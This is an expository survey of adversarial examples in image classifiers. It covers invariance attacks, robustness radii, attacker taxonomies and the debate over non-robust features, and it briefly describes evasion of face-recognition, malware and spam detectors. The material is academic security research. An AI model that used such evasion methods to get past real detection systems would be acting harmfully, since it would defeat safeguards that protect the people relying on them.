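A classifier can be too sensitive to some small changes and also ignore changes that should alter its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in 500 dimensions. The classifier labels each input by which of two spheres it lies on, where the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it is still right on almost every random test point.

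In the usual attack, the attacker starts on the outer sphere and rotates the point so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". In the invariance attack, the attacker starts on the inner sphere and adds length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner". Each attack fails when started from the other sphere, so a test that used only one would miss the errors the other exposes.

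Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based examples on MNIST, then the only image dataset on which classifiers resisted large perturbations. For each test digit, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for a small rotation or shift, and changed the test digit towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

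| Permitted change | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 does not guarantee that people will still see the same digit, even though random noise of that size is harmless and no two digits in Goodfellow's comparison were closer than 0.76. MNIST contains neat, centred digits, so the comparison leaves out images such as a 4 with a faint grey bar across the top, which may look like a 9 to people.

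Defended classifiers did worse on these images than undefended ones. When a change of 0.3 had led people to switch labels, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network from Mądry and colleagues that was trained against PGD at 0.3, and it never gave the new label. These percentages come from only about 21 images. The trend across models is stronger evidence because agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one.

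The clearest case is a classifier whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test images, it gives the original correct label after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is sound, but it bounds the corrupted-instance risk, and at this radius a low corrupted-instance risk no longer means that the answers are right.

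Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to patterns that predict the label in the dataset but change too little when the image is perturbed. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4, but it does not make a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits weakens such patterns. It brought the defended models closer to human answers, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

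### Very different inputs that keep the same answer

In October 2025, Nie, Zhang and colleagues proposed setting a minimum distance instead of a maximum in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. They count an input x' as adversarial if it is at least a distance δ from x and the classifier still gives it the true label of x. To find one, they repeatedly change the image in the direction that lowers the loss, whereas the usual attack raises it, so that the image changes a great deal while the network stays confident.

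They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. With the perturbation size set to 80 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the attacked network still gave the original label in 43.5% to 94.4% of cases, depending on the network and the method. The images looked like meaningless noise to a person. They hardly transferred, since other networks gave these images the original label less than 4% of the time.

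This definition is too broad. Two ordinary photographs of dogs can be very far apart in any norm, and a classifier that labels both "dog" is correct. The noise images are strange because people see no dog in them, but the formula does not include that condition. The noise images also fail Tramèr and colleagues' requirement that x' have a valid label of its own. The error-region definition does not apply either, because a classifier that must choose from a fixed list has no correct label for noise.

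Nie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could still use such an image to pass as an authorised user in a face-recognition system. The system should reject noise, so "no match" is a correct answer and accepting the image is an error. Whether these inputs count as adversarial examples therefore depends on whether the task includes an option to reject.

### Fitting the radius to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, still use a radius but make it depend on the task. They start from a Bayes optimal classifier. Any label would be equally good where natural inputs never occur, so they give those points the label of the nearest class. Their margin rate, Φ(r), is the probability that a random input lies within r of a point that this classifier labels differently. In the worked example, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the true boundary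 is at 0, so Φ(r) = r. This means that 5% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary.

Their first theorem turns this into a rule for choosing r. Pick a small probability η that one is willing to give up, and a radius with Φ(r) ≤ η. Then two things follow:

- The Bayes optimal classifier's corrupted-instance risk is within η of the lowest that any classifier can reach at that radius.
- Every classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has an ordinary error rate within η of the minimum.

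The proof uses the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error. An attacker can add errors to it only at inputs within r of its boundary, so its corrupted-instance risk is at most its ordinary error plus η. Any classifier's corrupted-instance risk is at least its own ordinary error, because unaltered inputs count too. The lowest possible corrupted-instance risk is therefore at most η above the minimum ordinary error, and so is the ordinary error of any classifier that achieves it.

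If each input's label is fixed, the theorem also implies that the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction η of the inputs. This bound can fail badly when labels are noisy. If the labels are nearly as random as coin tosses, two classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs and still have nearly the same error rate.

If the radius is even slightly above the permitted value, an inaccurate classifier can score as well as any other on robustness. Suppose that only two inputs occur, 0 and 1, equally often, and that their labels differ. At any radius up to 0.5, a classifier with its boundary halfway between them is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. At 0.51 the two neighbourhoods overlap, so every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 50%. A classifier that gives every input the same label achieves this minimum, although it mislabels half of the inputs. Once the radius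 exceeds 1, every classifier with the lowest risk gives both inputs the same label, so a training method that reliably minimises this risk would always produce an inaccurate classifier.

Even a radius that passes the theorem's test may not capture what one wants. Chowdhury and Urner's example has four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1. The left pair is 0.2 apart, so the radius there cannot exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal at radius 0.1, but it passes needlessly close to (1, 0.9). A boundary that rises to 1.45 on the right would leave a gap of 0.55 to each point there, but a test at radius 0.1 rates the two boundaries equally.

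Chowdhury and Urner therefore replace the fixed radius with an adaptive robust loss. For each input x, this loss uses the largest ball around x on which the Bayes optimal classifier's prediction stays the same. A classifier h fails at x if it misclassifies x or changes its prediction anywhere in that ball. The Bayes optimal classifier's adaptive loss equals its ordinary error, so it achieves both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness. They titled the 2022 version of their paper *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* after this result.

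*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also independently proposes that the region where a classifier must be robust should be based on the Bayes optimal classifier. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* instead drops the requirement that the answer stay constant near each input, and attributes the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy to that requirement.

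### What the adaptive radius costs

Nobody knows the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs, and if we did, we could use it instead of training another. Tramèr and colleagues ran into another form of this obstacle with distances. The exact adaptive loss also penalizes small errors in the boundary heavily. In the worked example, the classifier with its boundary at 0.1 has an ordinary error rate of 5% but an adaptive loss of 50%, because for every input above 0.1, the required ball reaches down to 0 and the classifier's answer changes at 0.1. Moving the boundary to 0.001 cuts the ordinary error to 0.05% but leaves the adaptive loss at 50%.

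For practical use, Chowdhury and Urner use the data in place of the unknown classifier. For each labelled example, they find the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label, and require the answer to stay the same within c·ρ of the example, where c is at most 1/2. If two examples with different labels are a distance d apart, each has a radius of at most d/2, so their requirements never contradict each other. In the four-point example, c = 1/2 gives the correct radii, 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. A smaller c leaves a gap between the balls, and a decision boundary anywhere in that gap meets the requirements.

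To train with this rule, they add random points from each ball to the training set and give them the label of the ball's centre. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on such data still approaches perfect accuracy as the number of examples grows, if the labels are not noisy. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the guarantee is not useful for images.

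They also trained small neural networks on five artificial datasets and six small tables of real measurements. The adaptive method had the lowest ordinary error, or tied for it, on ten of the eleven datasets. These runs used c = 2/3, which is outside the range that guarantees the balls don't overlap. On the artificial datasets, they estimated the adaptive loss by trying ten random points in each ball. Random sampling finds far fewer errors than an attacker does, so the true losses may be much higher.

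The nearest example in a dataset with a different label can be much further away than the nearest possible input with a different label. On MNIST, the closest digits are 0.76 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and half that distance would give every digit other than a 1 a radius of at least 0.38. But automated changes of only 0.3 led people to label 21% of digits differently.

The same seems to be true of photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, apart from a handful of noisy examples, differently labelled images in four standard datasets are well separated at the usual attack radii. According to *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), half the separation is several times the standard radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The half-distance rule would therefore set CIFAR-10 radii several times larger than 8/255, the size at which about 7% of the test images had already lost their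 label under attack. Consistent with this, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the CIFAR-10 training radius with the best accuracy was less than a fifth of the value derived from class separation. A c well below 1/2 would be safer for images, but someone would have to choose it, much as they previously had to choose the radius.

The adaptive radius also treats all directions alike, so it can't tell a new pen stroke from noise of the same size. Muthukumar and colleagues let the limit depend on direction as well. They call a direction u unsafe at x if going far enough along it changes the true label, and write g(x, u) for the distance to that change. The threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

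max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u. A perturbation that heads straight for another class has a threat of at least 1 when it arrives. Noise that is spread over thousands of directions goes only a little way in any unsafe one, so it can be large and still have a low threat. In tests on ImageNet, this measure separated harmless from label-changing perturbations about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements.

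Computing the exact threat again requires the true labelling. The practical version estimates the unsafe directions using the directions from x towards training images with other labels. It can therefore assign a low threat to an unusual input that people would label differently from x, if that input lies in none of those directions.

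## Sorting cases by the attacker's aims, knowledge and freedom

So far, the limits on a perturbation have come from keeping the label the same. Real attackers face other limits. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, but only as much as viewers will tolerate. Security researchers therefore start with the attacker. They ask which part of the system the attacker interferes with, what error the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, who moves first and which inputs the attacker may supply.

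### What the attacker interferes with and wants

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed an early scheme with three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Their running example is an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion.

- **Influence:** A causative attack changes what the classifier learns by tampering with its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses that the classifier already has.
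- **Security violation:** An integrity attack gets an intrusion labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity:** At the targeted end of this axis, the attacker cares about one input or a few. At the indiscriminate end, any undetected intrusion will do.

Adversarial examples are exploratory attacks, usually on integrity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls them evasion attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues call causative attacks poisoning attacks and add privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

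An attacker's influence can be impossible to judge from the input alone. Suppose a car's vision system misreads a stop sign that has a sticker on it. If the sticker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, this is evasion. If the attacker slipped pictures with the same sticker into the training data so that the model learned to react to it, this is a backdoor attack, and the sticker might do nothing to a model trained on clean data. The two attacks need different remedies.

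The word "targeted" causes confusion because researchers use it in two ways. For Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs. In most later work on image networks, it is aimed at a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey of attacks and defences, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) call the first property attack specificity and the second error specificity. A spam filter has only two labels, so an attacker has only one wrong label to aim for. Attack specificity still matters, because getting one particular message through is harder than getting any advertisement through.

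An attacker may also want to lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. Serban, Poll and Visser list this goal in an earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), but note that research on adversarial examples has not explored it. None of the formulas for adversarial risk would count this as a success, because they depend only on the label.

### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

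A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Even a black-box attacker can learn a lot. Barreno and colleagues point out that a reply such as "request denied" lets an attacker map which inputs the system accepts, and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough if the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

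These three labels are too coarse to compare attacks fairly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) divide the attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. Within each category, they rank one piece of information above another if an attacker could efficiently work out the second from the first. For example, someone with the model's parameters can compute its confidence score for every class, and someone with the scores can identify the predicted class. The scores and the network's design can't be ranked against each other, because neither is enough to work out the other.

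Fenaux and Kerschbaum's scheme shows that an attacker described as "black-box" can still know a lot about the target. Mądry and colleagues used the term for an attacker who trains an independent copy of the target network and attacks the copy. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, that attacker has the network's design, training data and original training procedure, as well as full knowledge of the defence, which is more than most outsiders know.

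Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on attacks, most of them recent, and compared reported success rates for a selection of them. The following figures are for undefended ImageNet networks:

| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | 99.5% |
| The model's scores for queries | 98.5% |
| Possible designs, the training data and the training procedure, but no access to the model | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% for three attacks |
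| The parameters, in some cases with training data or similar data | 95.6% to 100% |

So access to the answers alone was enough to defeat an undefended network almost every time. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the attacks used different norms, radii and networks. A fourth attack without access to the model succeeded only 19.1% of the time, but its developers reported a result for just one network. The table also does not cover defended models. Only one attack in this comparison was tried by its developers on defended ImageNet networks. It used the parameters and had an average success rate of 68.5%.

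Ranking attackers also helps check published results. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so a model should never appear safer against the better-informed attacker. If it does, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the result hardness inversion. It means the evaluation is incomplete, perhaps because the stronger attack got stuck, as the first attack on Biggio and colleagues' PDF networks did.

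Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the attacker's inputs come from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train the model on them, or train a detector to recognise them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can design inputs around the finished model and its detector, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Many published detectors failed for this reason when the security researchers Carlini and Wagner adapted their attacks to them. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting, so a filter that stops this month's spam may be worth having even if next month's spam gets past it.

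### Which inputs the attacker may supply

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of input, each with its own limit on the attacker:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** The attacker is handed an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers have to obey this limit and found no compelling example.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** The attacker is handed an ordinary input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. The illegal boxing stream is an example. It has to get past an automated copyright detector, but viewers accept cropping or a recording of a television screen.
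- **Non-suspicious input:** The attacker may supply anything that looks real to a person. For example, people banned from a building may disguise themselves to get past face-recognition cameras, as long as the guards notice nothing odd.
- **Content-constrained input:** The attacker may supply anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
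- **Unconstrained input:** The attacker may supply anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

A radius makes sense for the boxing pirate, at least in principle, because the pirate has to show one particular match, and changes can be measured from the original. A spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch, so there is no original to measure from.

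Whichever of the five kinds applies, an attacker who prints a pattern also faces physical limits, because the pattern has to work despite changes in lighting, distance and camera angle. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition systems, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs under varied conditions. The stickers resemble an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern confined to one part of the picture. The attacker can change the few pixels in a patch by any amount, so a patch breaks any ordinary ℓ∞ limit.

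A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. The attacker computes it from a sample of images and can then apply it to new ones without further calculation. Vassilev and colleagues report that such patterns also work across different network designs, which suggests that networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries.

Researchers call an adversarial example unrestricted if its maker did not have to keep it within a small distance of an original. The term covers several of the five kinds, so a defender who knows only that an image is unrestricted can't tell whether to expect a convincing new photograph or a meaningless pattern.

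### Six cases compared

The table sorts six cases, all exploratory, by attack specificity and kind of input. The last three columns apply definitions from three of the schemes. Serban and colleagues define an adversarial example as the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define it as an input that someone specifically crafted and that causes a wrong answer. The NIST glossary defines it as a modified test sample that causes an error once the model is in use.

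| Case | Input the attacker cares about | Kind of input | Small change to a correctly classified input? | Crafted to cause the error? | Modified test sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptibly altered photograph | One photograph | Indistinguishable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sticker on a road sign | One sign | Content-preserving | Only if size means the number of changed pixels | Yes | Yes |
| Universal perturbation | Most images | Indistinguishable if faint, otherwise content-preserving | Yes, if faint | Yes | Yes |
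| Nonsense image labelled with confidence | None in particular | Unconstrained | No | Yes | No |
| Altered malicious PDF that still works | One file, or any that does the job | Content-constrained | Only if a few changes are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Unaltered photograph the model gets wrong | Any photograph | Allowed under all five | No | No | No |

The altered photograph is the only case that satisfies all three definitions without qualification. The sticker is easy to see and counts as small only under the ℓ0 norm. In their 2018 survey, Serban and colleagues doubt that size should matter, arguing that a model cannot distinguish a large perturbation from a small one and that usually nobody is watching, so both are equally dangerous. Their formula still specifies the smallest change, because most published attacks try to minimize the change.

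The PDF example shows why a distance measured in the classifier's features can misrepresent what an attacker can do. A malware detector converts each file into a list of features, and some defence papers limit how many of these the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware writers would accept such a limit. Sophisticated malware writers already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, which can change the file a great deal without affecting what the program does. The feature list can also overstate the attacker's power, since a combination of features that fools the detector may not correspond to any working file.

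The schemes differ more on the nonsense image. It has no original, so neither the small-change definition nor the NIST glossary covers it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an adversarial example "grounded" if its maker started from a benign input, but they also allow ungrounded ones. Their list of possible labels includes a symbol that conventionally means "no answer", so any ordinary label would be wrong for meaningless noise. Such inputs can be useful to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite recordings that people could not understand but that voice assistants interpreted as commands.

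### Whether a misread, unaltered photograph counts

Nobody crafted or modified the unaltered photograph, so it meets none of the three definitions in the table. NIST also explicitly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues do count the photograph as an adversarial example, at least when an attacker supplies it. They adopt Goodfellow's intent-based definition and conclude that an input's status depends on who supplied it. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong.

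Some people fool image classifiers for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted pictures online that had fooled it. Some were ordinary photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone, while others were staged, such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users could only submit pictures and see the app's answer, and they presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. Researchers sometimes call unaltered inputs like these natural adversarial examples, especially when someone has collected them because they fool a model.

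The NIST document is not entirely consistent on this point. Its examples of real-world evasion attacks include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks or used deepfakes, while others showed the camera an image or video of someone else. Showing the camera a genuine picture of another person is clearly an attack, but it doesn't really involve a modified test sample.

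Fenaux and Kerschbaum score an attack by squaring its success rate and subtracting the square of the model's error rate on unaltered inputs. An attacker who does nothing scores 0, and a perfect attack on a perfect classifier scores 1. One attack in their comparison had a success rate of 45.4% against a network called Inception-v3, which already misclassifies 23.8% of unaltered images, so the attack scores only 0.149. The score has much the same purpose as the hybrid risk of Suggala and colleagues, which also leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes.

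It is best to record separately whether an attacker supplied the input and whether anyone altered it. A misclassified photograph that nobody altered counts as an attack if someone submitted it to fool the model, and as an ordinary mistake if it arrived by chance. Either way, it is not evidence that the model is sensitive to small changes.

The choice matters for defenders because many defences increase the ordinary error rate. By Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, an attacker who only submits unaltered photographs would succeed about 13 times as often against the most robust model as against the best undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that any increase in ordinary error should be assumed to make a system less secure unless someone shows otherwise.

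Gilmer and the other authors suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if it is wrong on a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees, and the paper includes his dissent. He argues that the volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method fill no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify them with high probability.

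Goodfellow argues that the choice of model depends on how often attacks occur. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of cases. On the CIFAR-10 figures, if attacks within the radius reduce the undefended model's accuracy to zero, the defended model makes fewer errors overall once such attacks exceed about 7% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. These calculations assume that all errors are equally serious, but for a spam filter, losing an important message is worse than letting an advertisement through.

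### Does small-perturbation research match real threats?

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues object that the rules describe almost no real attacker. They went through the examples that such papers give:

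- **Stop signs:** Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.
- **Number plates:** A subtly altered plate may fool a traffic camera's software, but people can review the photographs. A spray intended to overexpose the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewers too.
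- **Cheques:** A cheque that makes the bank's software read a larger amount than the one written on it will not get past a clerk who looks at it. A traditional forgery might.

Later evidence mostly supports the objection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. They also report a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Of 4,600 pages that the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none computed a perturbation by optimisation. However, the detector would not have marked a page as uncertain if the attack had fooled it completely, so the sample could have missed the most sophisticated attacks. Researchers have also evaded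 a commercial email filter by training a substitute model. This was a demonstration and not a crime, but it shows that such methods can work on real products.

The main reply is that the small-perturbation problem is a useful test, even if no attacker follows its rules. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow adds that basic research on small perturbations may have security uses later. There are also reasons to study them that don't involve attackers. Serban and colleagues mention worn sensors and small shifts in the data, neither of which should drastically change a model's behaviour.

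The problem has clear rules and has proved hard, but proposed solutions have been harder to evaluate than its inventors hoped. Finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

There is less support for the hope that solutions would carry over. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and let the attacker change the rest of the background freely. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across the image. This attack used no information about the network and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

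Small-perturbation tests are still useful despite this result. An imperceptible change preserves the content and arouses no suspicion, so attackers with more freedom can also use it if they know enough to find it. A model must therefore resist imperceptible changes to resist a well-informed attacker who may make any content-preserving change. The MNIST test shows that a model can resist changes within a small radius and still be easy to fool.

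The reply therefore justifies studying small perturbations as a machine learning problem, but it does not support the claim that a particular defence makes a real system safer. Supporting that claim requires identifying an attacker who wants the error and showing that the defence leaves the attacker no easier way to cause it.

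## Sorting cases by whether they use patterns in the data

Two attackers with the same aim, knowledge and freedom can still exploit different weaknesses. One might add a faint pattern that people can't see but that does distinguish photographs of cats from those of dogs. Another might exploit a quirk of one trained network that has nothing to do with cats or dogs. A defender might be able to remove the quirk through better training without reducing accuracy, but a classifier that ignores a predictive pattern loses information that helped it classify ordinary images.

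### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined predictive but fragile patterns mathematically. They consider tasks with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, with its values shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the definitions below, E is the average over natural inputs x with their labels y, and δ is any perturbation that the attacker may use.

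- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. This means that it is correlated with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. It stays correlated with the label even after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for every input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then reverse its correlation with the label.

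Suppose cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1) are equally common and each image has only two pixels, measured as differences from the average brightness. The bold pixel is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The faint pixel is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, so multiplying it by 10 gives a feature with variance 1. Both features have a usefulness of 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, an attacker can reduce the bold feature's usefulness only to 0.8. The faint feature is non-robust because the same attacker can change a cat's faint pixel from 0.1 to −0.1, which changes the feature from 1 to −1.

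A classifier that uses only the faint pixel classifies every natural image correctly but gets every attacked image wrong. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from relying on that pixel, because any feature that predicts the label helps lower the loss. Adversarial training discourages this reliance by training the network on PGD examples, where using the faint pixel raises the loss.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

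Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that real photographs contain such features and that ordinary attacks exploit them. Their main experiment has these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for every training image. In the random-target set, the choice is random. In the fixed-target set, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
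3. Use PGD to change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 so that the network gives it the target label.
4. Store each altered image with its target label. To a person, the images look unchanged and almost all of the labels look wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images.

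| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-target set, every image labelled "deer" shows a cat, yet the new network learned to recognise many real deer, so it must have learned this from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned those quirks and done badly on unaltered photographs.

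The fixed-target set also shows how strongly the new network relied on the faint patterns, because the visible ones pointed to a different label. The network gave unaltered test images their true label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list 16.2% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues then made another fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. A network trained on that set learned to call things that look like cats "deer", and it gave test images the true label only 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5% of the time.

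Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same faint patterns should make the same errors when an attacker changes those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a fixed-target set. Adversarial examples for the original network more often fooled ordinarily trained networks of the designs that had learned better from this set.

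### Did the new network learn something else?

Eric Wallace, one of several researchers who published comments on the experiment, suggested that the new network was learning to imitate the old one, since the old network had determined every perturbation. He showed that a network can also learn from images labeled with another model's ordinary mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's parameters. It may be copying the old network's features, but that agrees with their claim, because copied features would not help with new photographs unless they were predictive.

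A more serious problem with the random-target set is that PGD also shifts robust features slightly towards the target. When the targets are random, the visible content of an image carries no information about its new label, so the new network can learn from even a slight shift if it is consistent. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on the random-target set using only ten features, all provably robust at a small radius. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This is a lower limit on the leakage, since a more flexible classifier might have extracted more.

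On the fixed-target set, the same method gave 6.81% accuracy, worse than guessing. The robust features in that set point to the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. The 43.7% result is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

PGD may pick up real features simply because it follows the gradient. If aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, the quickest way to turn a "dog" into a "plane" may involve making the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to remove this effect. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the target network h, each from a different random start. The attack then looks for an x' within the radius that minimises

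L(h, x', t) + average over i of L(hᵢ, x', y)

where L is the loss, t is the target label, y is the true label and h₁ to h₁₀ are the extra networks. The first term pushes h towards the wrong label, and the other term keeps the extra networks on the right one. A change that makes the picture look more like an aeroplane to every network raises the second term, so the attack avoids it.

Nakkiran tested the adversarial examples on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, then repeated the fixed-target experiment with those examples. The perturbation radius was 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

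| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Also fools a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After retraining: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After retraining: agreement with the next label | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack is nearly as successful as PGD against its target, but its examples almost never transfer. A new network trained on them also learns nothing useful about unaltered images. Its 2.5% accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing because it learned the wrong labels from the visible content. These examples are adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit a quirk of one trained model rather than a predictive pattern in the data. Nakkiran also uses an artificial task with black and white squares to show that such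 bugs can arise without any non-robust features in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their title can be read that way, but in a footnote they allow for other causes and cite Nakkiran's examples. They claim that removing bugs from models will not be enough, because attackers can still exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the evidence for a link between features and transfer, since the new network learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer.

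Both sides agree that both kinds exist, but they differ on how much of an ordinary PGD perturbation is real features. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only traces of real features, a network trained on the fixed-target set would mostly follow the visible content. The network did not do this in their experiment, but it did in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with PGD, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The share of real features seems to depend on the attack and its radius.

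### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous, because under it every task has non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural inputs. In the two-pixel task, for example, a feature could equal the bold pixel on the two natural images and the opposite of the bold pixel everywhere else. This feature is as useful as the bold pixel, since usefulness depends only on natural inputs, but the slightest change to either natural image reverses the feature's sign.

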